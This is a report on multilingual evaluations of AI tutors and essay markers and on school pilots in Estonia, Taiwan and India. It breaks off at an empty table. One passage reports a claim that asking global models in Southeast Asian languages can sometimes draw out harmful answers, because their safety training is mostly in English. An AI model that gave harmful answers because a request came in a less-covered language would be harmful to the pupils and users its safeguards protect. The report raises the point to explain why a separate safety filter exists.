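A model that does well in exams may not be good at tutoring, giving feedback or marking. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models did well on maths tasks with a checkable solution but struggled to apply teaching principles. Models trained on the paper's 150,000 tutoring dialogues improved substantially.

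### Four teaching tasks in seven languages

Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and Cohere's Command A. They used 200 problems for tutoring and 1,000 examples for each of the other tasks.

**Identifying a misconception.** The model has to pick which of four misconceptions explains a pupil's wrong answer to a multiple-choice maths question. Experts matched one misconception to the answer, and the other three are random. This makes the task fairly easy, although guessing would score only 25%. For example, when a pupil thinks 6.079 is the largest number in a list, one of the wrong options is about multiplying square roots.

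**Choosing feedback.** The model has to choose the comment that fits a pupil's answer from four options, each written for a different answer to the question, including the correct answer. For example, a pupil says that a film starting at 8.50pm and lasting 2 hours 52 minutes ends at 11.02pm. The pupil has added 8.50 and 2.52 as decimals, so the useful comment is that an hour has 60 minutes, not 100.

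**Tutoring.** The model talks to a weaker model that plays a pupil with a wrong solution. The researchers record how often the pupil reaches the right answer (*S*) and how often this happens without the tutor revealing it first (*A*). The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

tutoring score = 2 × *S* × *A* / (*S* + *A*)

**Grading a translation.** The model marks a translated sentence from 1 to 5, then marks the same sentence with one word replaced at random. It succeeds if it gives the damaged version a lower mark. A model that marked at random would succeed 40% of the time.

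The table shows the reported averages, which leave out translation grading. The other columns show the six models' average published score on each task with English instructions.

| Language | Reported average (%) | Misconceptions | Feedback | Tutoring | Translation grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.9 | 95.5 | 41.3 | 80.7 | – |
| Ukrainian | 67.8 | 94.4 | 35.8 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Arabic | 67.4 | 92.2 | 34.9 | 75.4 | 98.5 |
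| Farsi | 66.2 | 92.4 | 34.4 | 69.4 | 95.0 |
| Hindi | 63.1 | 92.4 | 35.5 | 73.6 | 82.6 |
| Czech | 55.3 | 94.6 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 98.4 |
| Telugu | 49.7 | 89.9 | 31.2 | 36.6 | 53.0 |

The reported averages for Hindi and Telugu seem to include runs with translated instructions, which lowered the scores. With English instructions only, the average across the three tasks is 67.2% in Hindi (about the same as in Arabic) and 52.6% in Telugu, compared with 72.5% in English.

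Models had problems with feedback and tutoring that better language skills would not fix. Their feedback scores were low even in English, and they often chose the comment written for the correct answer, reasoning that it gave the pupil the most information. Claude did this on 75% of the English questions and scored 17%, worse than guessing. It also revealed the answer in 84% of its English tutoring conversations.

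Some of the feedback marked wrong may have been right. In one published example, six pencils cost £1.50 and a pupil says that three cost 25p, which is the price of one. One of the comments points this out, but the answer key lists a different comment as correct, about an arithmetic mistake in halving £1.50. If the full dataset contains many such errors, the scores understate what the models can do.

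### What went wrong in Telugu and Czech

Gupta and colleagues attribute the poor Telugu results largely to Command A and Mistral Large, neither of which officially supports the language. There is also very little Telugu text on the web. But stronger models' tutoring scores fell sharply too. GPT-4o dropped from 94.7% in English to 50.1% in Telugu, and Llama from 97.0% to 39.5%.

The main reason was that they gave away answers. GPT-4o's simulated pupil reached the right answer in 77.5% of the Telugu conversations, but GPT-4o had already revealed it in 40.5% of all the Telugu conversations. The pupil therefore reached the answer without being told it in only 37%, so the score was 2 × 77.5 × 37 / (77.5 + 37) = 50.1. In English, GPT-4o gave the answer away in only 2.5% of conversations.

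In Czech, the models identified misconceptions and chose feedback about as well as in any language except English. Tutoring accounts for most of the fall in the average. The researchers read some of the conversations and found distractingly frequent switches between formal and informal Czech. Mistral scored just 2.9% on tutoring because it revealed the answer in nearly every conversation that ended well. Gemini rarely did so and scored 70.2%, which shows that a model of that generation could tutor in Czech.

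The simulated pupil may partly explain the poor results. If the weaker model was poor at Czech or Telugu, it may have failed to use good hints that a child would have followed.

### Should the instructions be in the pupil's language?

Gupta and colleagues also translated the instructions to the models, while keeping the questions in the pupil's language. The average score was 71.6% with English instructions and 66.2% with translated ones, excluding tutoring, which they tested only with English instructions. Some scores fell much further, such as Mistral's for identifying misconceptions in Telugu, which dropped from 89.7% to 35.5%.

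People who knew the languages checked the translated instructions but did not write them, so unnatural phrasing may have contributed. Models also learn to follow instructions mostly from English examples. Exceptions occurred especially in translation grading, where Gemini's Telugu score rose from 51.9% to 82.1%. A developer in Odisha could reasonably start with English instructions that ask for replies in Odia, then compare them with instructions written by an Odia-speaking teacher.

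*Simulating LLM-to-LLM Tutoring for Multilingual Math Feedback* (Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) examines which language works best for hints. Llama models gave hints to two smaller "pupil" models that had solved maths problems incorrectly in 11 languages. When the larger Llama gave the hints and the pupil's instructions were in the pupil's language, English hints raised accuracy by an average of 13.8% relative to its starting level. Hints written in the pupil's language, from instructions in that language, raised it by 12.6%.

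This result is weak evidence about children, because the simulated pupils had learnt from a lot of English text, whereas a ten-year-old in Odisha may not be able to read an English hint at all. One of the two models also gained more from hints in its own language when that language was Bengali, Swahili, Telugu or Thai (14.9% against 12.1%).

### What machine translation does to the comparison

Gupta and colleagues used machine translation for the misconception and feedback questions, and it made some mistakes. In Hindi, it translated "round", meaning approximate, as a circle, and "property", meaning a quality, as possessions. In Czech, it turned "co-interior angles" into "interior angles".

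The researchers therefore accept that they can't be sure the models cause the gaps between English and other languages. In the maths test that Peter and colleagues corrected, better translations alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's Telugu score from 92.8% to 99.2%.

Comparisons between models in the same language are safer, because every model saw the same translation. GPT-4o identified 95.2% of misconceptions in Telugu, so most of those questions must have been clear enough to answer. Bad translation can't explain the collapse in Czech and Telugu tutoring, because the team did not translate the tutoring problems.

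### How much has changed by late 2026?

All six models are now old. The closest recent evidence on teaching in a less-resourced language is about early reading. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested about 120 models on 135 questions about Swahili, drawn from Kenyan teaching materials, and 137 about English, drawn from British ones. One question asks how many consonant sounds the letters *dh* stand for in *fedha*, the Swahili word for money. The answer is one, and a teacher needs to know this to choose words that beginners can sound out.

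The best models scored above 90% in both languages. Experts told the team informally that a trained Swahili teacher would score about 80–90%. Cheaper and smaller models scored much lower in Swahili.

| Model or group | English (%) | Swahili (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Models that need a data centre, average | 91 | 79 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash, the best at up to $0.10 per million tokens | 96.4 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, the best small enough for a phone or tablet | 91.7 | 51.9 |
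| Models for phones and tablets, average | 47 | 24 |

The true gap may be larger. The team dropped questions that all ten models in a trial panel got right, which removed 58% of the original questions about English but only 28% of those about Swahili. Also, all the questions were written in English, so a model didn't have to understand or write Swahili sentences. Lelièvre and colleagues are still developing tests of whether models can use this knowledge to write texts for beginning readers.

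Longer answers still seem worse in some languages. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), a model rated open-ended answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the model was just biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher.

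Models are also worse at diagnosing pupils' errors than their results on four-option questions suggest. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested whether models could spot misconceptions behind correct answers. Gemini 3 Flash found 70.5% of the 61 cases, but it also wrongly flagged 8.9% of 2,221 pupils who had understood. That is about 43 correct flags and nearly 200 false ones, so a teacher who followed up every flag would mostly be talking to pupils who didn't need help.

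The gap has therefore narrowed most clearly in what large models know about a language. An October 2026 review, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, still treats it as an open question whether a model that can diagnose errors, guide pupils and withhold answers in one language can also do so in another.

### A tutor trained for African languages

Training a model on tutoring conversations can improve it, at least on similar conversations. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) adapted two global open models to teach ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Zulu. They collected nearly 195,000 dictionary entries and had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn some of them into lessons. They then instruction-tuned the models and used preference training to favour Gemini's answers over those of small, weaker models.

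GPT-5.2 scored how well the results followed the request, how complete they were as lessons, and how accurate and clear they were. The average score rose from 58.5 to 69.9 for Llama 3 8B and from 59.9 to 65.9 for Gemma 3 12B. Both models improved in all ten languages. The largest gain was in Amharic, where Llama rose from 53.0 to 68.5.

Four regional models that other developers had trained further on African languages did much worse, scoring between 32 and 41. Belay and colleagues suggest that this training didn't suit the task, which was to explain African languages in English to English-speaking beginners. Catastrophic forgetting might also have contributed.

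The gains may not carry over to other lessons, because the test came from the same dictionaries and methods as the training data. The team also didn't test a leading commercial model as a tutor. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the lessons the smaller models imitated, may well have outscored them. For a school, the main appeal of the smaller models is that they can run on local equipment. The results don't yet show that they could help a Hausa-speaking child with maths in Hausa.

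### Marking school-leaving essays

#### Estonia

Essay marks from models can be compared directly with marks from people. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) used 1,545 Estonian essays from national trial exams, each marked by two local assessors. The models scored nine aspects separately from 0 to 3, including argument, vocabulary and punctuation. The team then compared the total, out of 27, with the average of the two assessors' marks.

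| School year and model | Average bias (points) | Average error (points) | Within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 9, GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| Year 9, o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| Year 9, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| Year 12, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| Year 12, GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

The human range favours the models because it can be wider than the gap between the two assessors' totals. Its lower end is the sum of the lower marks on each aspect, and its upper end is the sum of the higher marks. Another comparison in the study is too harsh on the models. It compares their errors with each assessor's distance from the average of the two assessors' marks, but each assessor's own mark makes up half of that average. If assessors' errors are independent and equally large, a third assessor would typically be about 1.7 times as far from the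 average as the first two.

Human marking was not very consistent either. In the real year 12 exam in 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third assessor because the first two disagreed too much, and 60% of the 96 appeals led to a higher mark.

GPT-4.1 marked the older pupils much too leniently, and stricter instructions reduced its bias only to 4.27 points. Most of its error was in the same direction, so subtracting a fixed number of points might help more. An exam board would need a sample of teacher-marked essays to work out how many. For punctuation and spelling, statistical models built on Estonian correction tools did better than the language models, though the statistical models had the advantage that they could give fractional marks.

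#### Austria

Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, had much less success when they tested four open models on 101 school-leaving exams in German. On a five-grade scale, the best set-up, using Llama 3.3 70B, gave the same final grade as the examiner only 32.8% of the time. Mixtral gave almost everyone a 3.

Exact matches treat a near miss and a serious error alike. A measure called quadratic weighted kappa counts larger errors more heavily:

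kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between marks / average squared difference expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) gives 0.70 as the usual minimum for automated scoring. In Austria, the set-up that matched the most grades exactly had a kappa of only 0.23. Another set-up, which gave the model one similar marked essay as a guide, matched slightly fewer grades but had a kappa of 0.48.

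German has far more digital text than Estonian, so a shortage of training text is unlikely to explain the difference. The Austrian team used smaller models and poor scans, and the models treated some scanning errors as pupils' mistakes. Only one examiner had marked each exam, so it is unclear how often two Austrian teachers would have agreed.

### Testing a tool before using it

Gupta and colleagues advise checking that a model works for the specific task and language before using it. The best test of a tutoring model in Odisha would use real mistakes by local pupils. Teachers could check whether each reply identifies the mistake, gives a hint the pupil can use and withholds the answer.

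Using another model as the judge would be cheaper but riskier. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists earlier studies in which model judges did worse in languages such as Bengali. Burkert and colleagues found that their model judges agreed with people as well in low-resource languages as in others (a correlation of 0.78). But these judges scored sentences that had been translated from English and back, so they may only have had to compare English with English.

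The test also has to be large enough. Suppose a tutor gives an acceptable reply to 70% of mistakes in English, and a school wants to know whether the share falls to 63% in Odia. If it uses different mistakes in each language, the number it needs per language is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.63 × 0.37) / 0.07² ≈ 709

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With only 200 items per language, the school could not reliably detect a fall smaller than about 13 points.

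Using the same mistakes in both languages usually needs far fewer, because some are easy or hard in any language. What matters then is how often the two results differ. If the tutor succeeds only in English on 12% of the items and only in Odia on 5%, the difference is still 7 points, and the results differ on 17% of items:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.17 − 0.07²) / 0.07² ≈ 264

Teachers would then judge 528 replies instead of 1,418. Someone who knows both languages should check the translations first, or the results may reflect the quality of the translation rather than the tutoring. The mistakes should also come from many pupils and topics, since 264 versions of the same fractions error would show only how well the tutor handles that error.

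To test a model's marking, the school can have two teachers and the model mark the same essays independently. If the model differs from each teacher about as much as the teachers differ from each other, it may be good enough for practice essays. The school should also check the average bias in each year group, because Gemini 2.0 Flash was too strict with Estonia's year 9 pupils and too lenient with those in year 12.

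## Do school systems do better with a regional model or an adapted global one?

An adapted global model is probably the better choice for explaining most school subjects, because the best global models answer factual and reasoning questions more accurately. The case for regional models is stronger for speech, translation and scanned books in languages that global companies neglect. No published study seems to compare the two in the same schools, so this judgement is based on test scores and on what happened where schools adopted one or the other.

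Estonia gave its upper secondary pupils a version of ChatGPT that follows local teaching rules. A primary school in Taiwan tried a chatbot that uses a Taiwanese model. In India, a centre for AI in education has released models that developers can build into school software.

### The case for adapting a global model

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that only a few countries can build a frontier model, one about as capable as the world's best, and that most governments need to work out how to adapt the best available model to their own needs.

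Estonian, for example, has only about a million speakers. Aedmaa and Uiboaed (2025), in *Advancing Language Resources*, report that the Estonian Language Institute had collected 8.03 billion words of text by November 2025, just over half of its target. This much text is enough to train an existing model further, but EstLLM, the Estonian version of Llama described earlier, scored far below the best commercial models on state exams.

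A school system that rents a global model also gets improvements without paying for more training. When OpenAI announced its agreement with Estonia, it said that ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, comes with the company's latest models, security controls and compliance with European data law. A ministry that ran its own model would have to arrange these itself.

OpenAI also limits what a government can ask for. Localisation may change ChatGPT's language or tone, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected reply what kind of information is missing and why. It must also label anything added.

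Suppose a ministry wanted pupils to learn only its own account of a border war. Under this policy, ChatGPT could explain the war to them in the national language and in words that suit a 15-year-old, but it could not leave out the other country's account without telling them. A downloaded model lacks this protection because whoever runs it can retrain it.

The rule is harder to apply to an ordinary syllabus, which always gives some facts more space than others. A textbook in Odisha might spend a chapter on the state's history and a page on the French Revolution, while the web text used to train a model probably contains far more about the revolution. OpenAI doesn't explain in its statement when following a syllabus would count as changing the balance of facts. Its promises also cover only the products it offers directly to the public, such as ChatGPT, not apps that other organisations build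 on its models.

### The case for a regional model

The main argument for a regional model is control. A country that holds the model's weights can keep the same version for years, retrain it when the syllabus changes and run it on its own machines. No foreign company can withdraw the model or raise its price. The Carnegie Endowment cites data showing that 73% of existing language models came from the United States and China, so most other countries depend on foreign companies to decide which languages to support.

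Global companies have little commercial reason to serve a language with few paying users. AI Singapore, which makes SEA-LION, works with companies and governments in the region on "offspring" models for smaller languages, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. The organisation is also working on smaller models for local devices, which would suit a school with a poor internet connection.

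Mark Pereira, who heads partnerships for AI Singapore's products, also argues that companies do most of their safety training in English, so people can sometimes get a harmful answer from a global model by asking in a Southeast Asian language. AI Singapore has built a filter called SEA-Guard to recognise abuse and references to self-harm in the region's languages. The filter is a separate model, so a school could presumably use it alongside a global model such as ChatGPT.

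AI Singapore also publishes its datasets, so outsiders can check what it trained SEA-LION on. But these datasets cover only the text that AI Singapore added to existing models. It now builds SEA-LION on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, whose developers are American, Chinese and Swiss. Meta, for example, has not made Llama's training data readily available.

A regional model can therefore reduce a country's dependence on foreign companies without ending it. A quarter of the new Southeast Asian models in 2024 were built on Qwen, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that these could inherit Chinese political sensitivities, just as models built on Llama could inherit Western ones. AI Singapore uses four base models, which protects it if one company stops releasing its weights. Malaysia's MaLLaM has no foreign base model because it was trained from scratch, on 90 billion tokens, but NVIDIA and Microsoft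 helped, and its largest version has only 5 billion weights.

Whether pupils benefit when a ministry controls its own model depends on the government. The ministry can add local history that global models miss, but it can also remove history it finds embarrassing, and no supplier's rules would require it to tell pupils it has done so.

### Estonia's version of ChatGPT

Estonia's AI Leap programme (TI-Hüpe) began because pupils were already using AI. Between 64% and 90% of them used commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to Apolitical, a website where public servants share their projects. The organisers feared that pupils who got finished answers would stop working through problems, and they didn't think a ban would be credible.

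#### What they changed

The education ministry, OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu adapted ChatGPT Edu together, mainly by changing how it teaches. If a pupil requests an essay on the Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes one, while the AI Leap app first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time.

Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for the app's behaviour. For example, it should help pupils to plan, prompt them to find their own mistakes and ask them to explain their reasoning. The team continuously tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it when it falls short. Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that the foundation that runs AI Leap has its own team refining the app's system prompts, so the adjustments may mostly be changes to the app's instructions.

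The app keeps its answers short and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. It can recognise warning signs in a conversation and direct the pupil to Estonian support services. Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation, told Thian that a pupil in trouble needs the local emergency number, 112, not the American 911.

The Estonian Language Institute helps improve the models' Estonian and their knowledge of Estonian culture. It also runs a public leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, with six tests that cover areas such as idioms, terminology, trivia and resistance to propaganda. A ministry can use tests like these to check a foreign supplier's model before each school year.

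The leaderboard's overall score is the plain average of whichever tests a model has taken, so it can mislead when models have taken different tests. Suppose two models both score 90 and 80 on two tests, and one of them also scores 40 on a third. That model's average is 70, while the model that skipped the third test averages 85. Scores on the individual tests are a better basis for comparison.

The app's fit with the national curriculum is less clear. In February 2026, OpenAI said the pilot incorporated local curricula. But the slides *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26* (Visak, 2026) list Estonian curricula among the improvements planned for the next school year, so that work was probably unfinished.

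#### The launch and its cost

Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), a notice from the European Union's education information network, gave 1 September 2025 as the date when about 20,000 pupils would start using the app. But schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until parliament changed the law that December, and pupils got access in late January 2026. A ministry with its own regional model might well have needed the same change in the law.

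The pilot year has a budget of €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private partners such as the telecoms company Telia. That is about €160 for each of the roughly 20,000 pupils and 4,900 teachers. The budget also covers teacher training and research, so the €160 is not the price of the app, and the cost of localisation can't be worked out from these figures.

#### Take-up and pupils' opinions

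By March 2026, 7,700 pupils had activated accounts, and just under half used the app each week. Visak gives the May figures and the results of a spring survey of 182 pupils.

| Measure | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils invited | 19,674 | – |
| Accounts opened | 12,417 (63% of those invited) | 80% |
| Monthly users | 5,705 (46% of account holders) | 60% |
| Overall satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.07 | 4.2 |
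| Recommendation score | −27.5 | above 0 |

About 29% of the invited pupils used the app in a given month, and take-up missed the programme's own targets. Apolitical notes that the programme isn't trying to increase use for its own sake, and an app that pupils open only when they are stuck could still be useful.

The recommendation score is the percentage of pupils who would strongly recommend the app minus the percentage who would be unlikely to. About 20% would strongly recommend it, so about 47% must have been unlikely to. Only 1.5% of account holders seem to have answered the survey. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 points, which would still leave the score well below zero. The sample may not have been random, since annoyed pupils might be more likely to reply.

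Pupils' main complaints were that the app asked too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT was better. Other pupils liked that it didn't give them the answer, and one compared it to an assistant teacher. Around 900 pupils who tested the app in late 2025 had also liked being asked questions. A regional model with the same teaching rules would face the same competition from free ChatGPT, so these complaints aren't a reason to avoid a global model. They do suggest that even a tutor well adapted to what teachers want can lose pupils to ChatGPT.

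The language rule also confused pupils, because the app answered in Estonian while they were studying a foreign language, although language lessons were supposed to be an exception. Next year, the foundation plans to make the app more flexible and extend it to 38,000 more pupils, in new tenth-grade classes and vocational schools.

Teachers were more positive. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on its school partnerships, reports a survey in which 794 of 828 Estonian teachers used AI for work. Those who estimated how much time they saved gave an average of 1.8 hours a week. But the programme had given teachers premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts, so the survey reveals little about the pupils' localised app. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial of that app with Stanford University and OpenAI.

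### Taiwan's TAIDE chatbot

TAIDE (Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine) is a Taiwanese model that serves local languages such as Hokkien and Hakka. Lee Chang-Shing's team at the National University of Tainan used it to build a chatbot for learning English and Taiwanese, the local form of Hokkien. The team began a pilot at Rende Elementary School in Tainan in September 2024. Thian describes how it went in *Taiwan's experience getting a local-language AI past the classroom door*.

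The team had first tried a translation model from Meta, which struggled with Taiwanese expressions in the school's materials. This is a good reason to use a regional model, because mistranslated idioms are a serious fault in a language lesson. The team used those materials to train and improve its own models, and instructed the chatbot to keep its replies short and on the lesson's topic.

Pupils spoke with the chatbot on tablets in class and in after-school clubs, and families could join in. The textbook publisher Jen-Pin and the robotics company NUWA took part. Taiwan's national computing centre stores the recordings and provides computing support. The school partly paid teachers for the extra time they spent learning to use the system, and provided a room with better equipment and network access.

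The system combines Taiwan's TAIDE, which does the translation, with Whisper, an open model from OpenAI that turns the pupils' speech into text. The team trained Whisper further on Taiwanese. Because Whisper's weights are open, they could do this without giving OpenAI control over the classroom system. Even a project built around a regional model can therefore gain from adapting a global one.

The first difficulties in the classroom had little to do with language. Logging in was complicated enough to disrupt lessons, so the team replaced usernames and passwords with codes on scratch cards. Some teachers worried that their lack of skill would slow the class down, or that the chatbot would add to their work. The team simplified the screens, visited the school to demonstrate the system and helped when something went wrong.

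Estonia had similar trouble with a global model. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, is based on interviews that a member of AI Leap's pupil programme held with 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools. In some schools, people didn't know how to create an account or change a password. The interviewer was most surprised by how much the schools differed.

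The Taiwanese team used interviews with teachers, feedback and usage records to improve the chatbot, but these sources can't show whether pupils learnt more Taiwanese than they would have from ordinary lessons or from a global model.

### India's models for speech, translation and scanned text

Bodhan AI is a centre for AI in education at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (Deccan Chronicle, 5 September 2026) reported that Bodhan AI had released four models with AI4Bharat, a group that develops language technology for India. The models recognise speech, generate speech, translate, and read text from images. The speech recognition model handles 27 Indian languages, and the model that reads text from images handles 23.

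These models transcribe speech, translate, and read text aloud, which global models may do badly in Indian languages. They are not tutors, but a developer can combine them with any model. For instance, a ten-year-old in Odisha could ask the question about the farmer's rice aloud. One model would transcribe it in Odia, a second would translate it into English, and a global model would explain how to find a quarter of 240. The translation model would then translate the explanation into Odia, and the speech model would read it to her.

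Each step can introduce an error. If transcription, translation, explanation and translation back each succeeded 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all four would succeed in 81% of cases (0.95⁴). If the global model handled Odia well, the developer could skip both translations, which would raise the figure to 90%. The developer therefore needs to test the whole chain on children's voices and real homework, as well as each model separately.

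Better text recognition for Indian scripts could be useful sooner. It would reduce the hand-checking that scanned schoolbooks need, which would make it cheaper to give the right page to any model, regional or global.

Developers can download the weights of Bodhan AI's models and run them on their own machines, or use versions hosted on infrastructure under Indian control. A state or school that downloads the models has more control but has to pay for computers and for people to maintain them. The models are so new that there has been little time to measure their effect on pupils.

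### How the three projects compare

| | Estonia | Taiwan | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | ChatGPT Edu | TAIDE, with OpenAI's Whisper | Four models from Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat |
| What they localised | Teaching style, language, safety advice | Translation, speech recognition, lesson content | Speech, translation, text recognition |
| Who did it | Ministry, University of Tartu, OpenAI | National University of Tainan, with companies | A university centre and a language technology group |
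| Known costs | €4 million for the pilot year, including training and research | State computing, and some school money for teachers' time | Open weights, but users must provide computing |
| What they reported | Take-up, satisfaction, teachers' time | Use, feedback, teachers' concerns | Number of languages covered |

Some governments use both kinds of model. Singapore, the home of SEA-LION, joined OpenAI's education programme for countries in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says it is supporting tools that Singapore's education ministry and government technology agency are building, including some to help pupils learn their mother tongues, where a regional model might be expected to have the advantage. But the ministry is trying tools from several suppliers, so its decision to work with OpenAI doesn't show that SEA-LION had failed.

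OpenAI's figures from other countries measure how much students and teachers use AI tools. In Jordan, more than a million students have used an AI assistant called Siraj. In Kazakhstan, 44,000 educators sent 1.5 million prompts to ChatGPT Edu in the first month, or about 34 each. According to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, OpenAI accepts that accounts, use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advises governments to commission independent evaluations that the supplier can't veto.

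### What should decide the choice?

#### Quality of answers

The evidence is clearest on quality, where the best global models lead on local exams in languages with a reasonable amount of digital text, such as Estonian and Portuguese. A ministry that wants help across the whole curriculum in such a language should start with one of them. A regional model could do better in a language that global models barely handle, but only a test in that language can show whether it does. In Taiwan, a regional model was worth using because the lesson was about the language itself.

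#### Cost

The cost depends on the language and on how much pupils use the system. In the first section's example, 100,000 tutoring chats a month cost about $100 in English and $500 in Odia at OpenAI's prices. A ministry could instead run an open model on a rented H200 chip, which at $3 an hour costs about $2,200 a month whether pupils use it or not. Renting the chip becomes cheaper than using the global model at around 440,000 chats a month in Odia and 2.2 million in English.

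Even at the Odia price, Estonia's 5,705 monthly users would each need to have about 77 chats a month to make the chip worthwhile. Including engineers' salaries would raise that number, while longer chats, or adding textbook pages to each question, would lower it. A ministry could also pay for a regional model by the token, and for Odia, Sarvam AI's model would be far cheaper than OpenAI's.

These amounts are small compared with the €4 million that Estonia budgeted for a year of AI Leap. Schools must pay for training, support and teachers' time with either kind of model, so token prices are unlikely to determine the choice unless the school system is very large or its language needs many tokens.

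#### Privacy and offline use

A school that runs a model on its own computers needn't send pupils' words anywhere, but owning a regional model doesn't guarantee privacy. The Taiwanese team uses recordings of pupils to improve its speech recognition, so pupils' voices leave the school. The team asks for consent, cuts the recordings into short clips and removes identifying details. Using these recordings makes sense if recordings of children speaking Taiwanese are scarce.

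On privacy, contracts and laws seem to matter at least as much as where the model comes from. In Estonia, OpenAI isn't allowed to train its models on pupils' conversations, and the data stays in Europe. The law treats the conversations as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the pupil's consent. The researchers running the trial do use chat logs.

Schools with unreliable internet need a model they can download. Lee's team is working on a version of its system that runs on school computers, partly because an interruption at the national computing centre can stop a lesson. The need to work offline rules out ChatGPT, but it doesn't by itself favour a regional model, because global companies also release small models with open weights. One of these, Gemma 3 12B, beat EstLLM on the Estonian exams.

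#### National control

A government can't work out from test scores how much quality to give up for control. It might accept a weaker model for history and civics to avoid depending on a foreign company's judgement, and still use the strongest available model for physics. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment*, which summarises a study by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, lists risks of both options, including price rises from a foreign supplier and lower quality and security in an Estonian system.

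A government can keep some control without owning a model. Estonia's 19 criteria, the Language Institute's tests and its growing collection of text don't depend on ChatGPT. If OpenAI raised its prices, the ministry could run the same tests on Gemini or an open model and transfer its instructions. To switch, it would need a contract it can end and pupil logins that the supplier doesn't own. A ministry that prepares these first can start with the model that does best today and replace it when a regional one catches up.

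## Do pupils learn more when the system is localised?

Nobody has yet shown that pupils learn more from an AI tutor when it is localised. Young children can gain a lot from good teaching in a language they speak, and some trials have found that pupils learn more with an AI tutor than without one. But no published trial seems to have given some pupils a general tutor and others a localised version of the same tutor.

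The gains from local-language teaching and from AI tutoring can't be added together to predict how much pupils would learn from an AI tutor in their own language. A programme taught in a local language raised reading scores by 0.64 standard deviations (SD) in Uganda, and an AI tutor raised English scores by 0.23 SD in Nigeria. But the Ugandan children were learning to read from a teacher, while the Nigerian pupils were teenagers practising English.

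### Teaching in a language that pupils know

*The Legacy of Colonial Language Policies and Their Impact on Student Learning* (Laitin, Ramachandran and Walter, 2019) studied schools in north-west Cameroon that taught grades 1 to 3 in Kom, a local language, instead of English. Pupils at these schools scored 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations (SD) higher than pupils at similar schools that taught in English. At the end of grade 5, two years after switching to English, they were still 0.4 to 0.6 SD ahead. Few schools took part, so a few unusually good teachers could have affected the result.

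The Ugandan trial shows that teaching in the local language isn't enough by itself. In *Making the Grade*, Kerwin and Thornton (2021) tested a first-grade reading programme taught in Leblango. The full programme raised reading scores by 0.64 SD and writing scores by 0.45 SD. A cheaper version used the same language but gave teachers less support and fewer materials. It did not clearly improve reading, and it lowered scores on some advanced writing skills by 0.33 SD.

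A trial in Kenya by Piper, Zuilkowski and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of language. Some schools received new materials and teacher training for English and Kiswahili lessons. Others received the same, plus reading lessons in the local mother tongue, Kikamba or Lubukusu. *Implementing Mother Tongue Instruction in the Real World* (2016) reports that the mother-tongue programme raised reading scores in those languages by 0.3 to 0.6 SD compared with ordinary schools. But *Examining the Secondary Effects of Mother-Tongue Literacy Instruction in Kenya* (2018), which compares the two programmes, finds that pupils with mother-tongue lessons did no better in English or Kiswahili and somewhat worse in maths. Teachers had hardly increased their use of the mother tongue in other subjects, so the trial provides little evidence about learning maths in it.

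These results support giving a ten-year-old in Odisha explanations in Odia if she can't follow them in English. They don't show whether she would learn more if the tutor also used her textbook or could discuss the festival of Raja.

### Learning with an AI tutor

Three trials in West Africa are the most relevant to this question, because they took place in ordinary schools where many pupils speak another language at home. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel and colleagues, 2024) describes the Ghanaian trial. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, Stanford University, November 2026) reviews 52 studies, including the trial in Sierra Leone. The table also includes two trials from that review that compared versions of one system.

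| Country | Tool | Pupils and length | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
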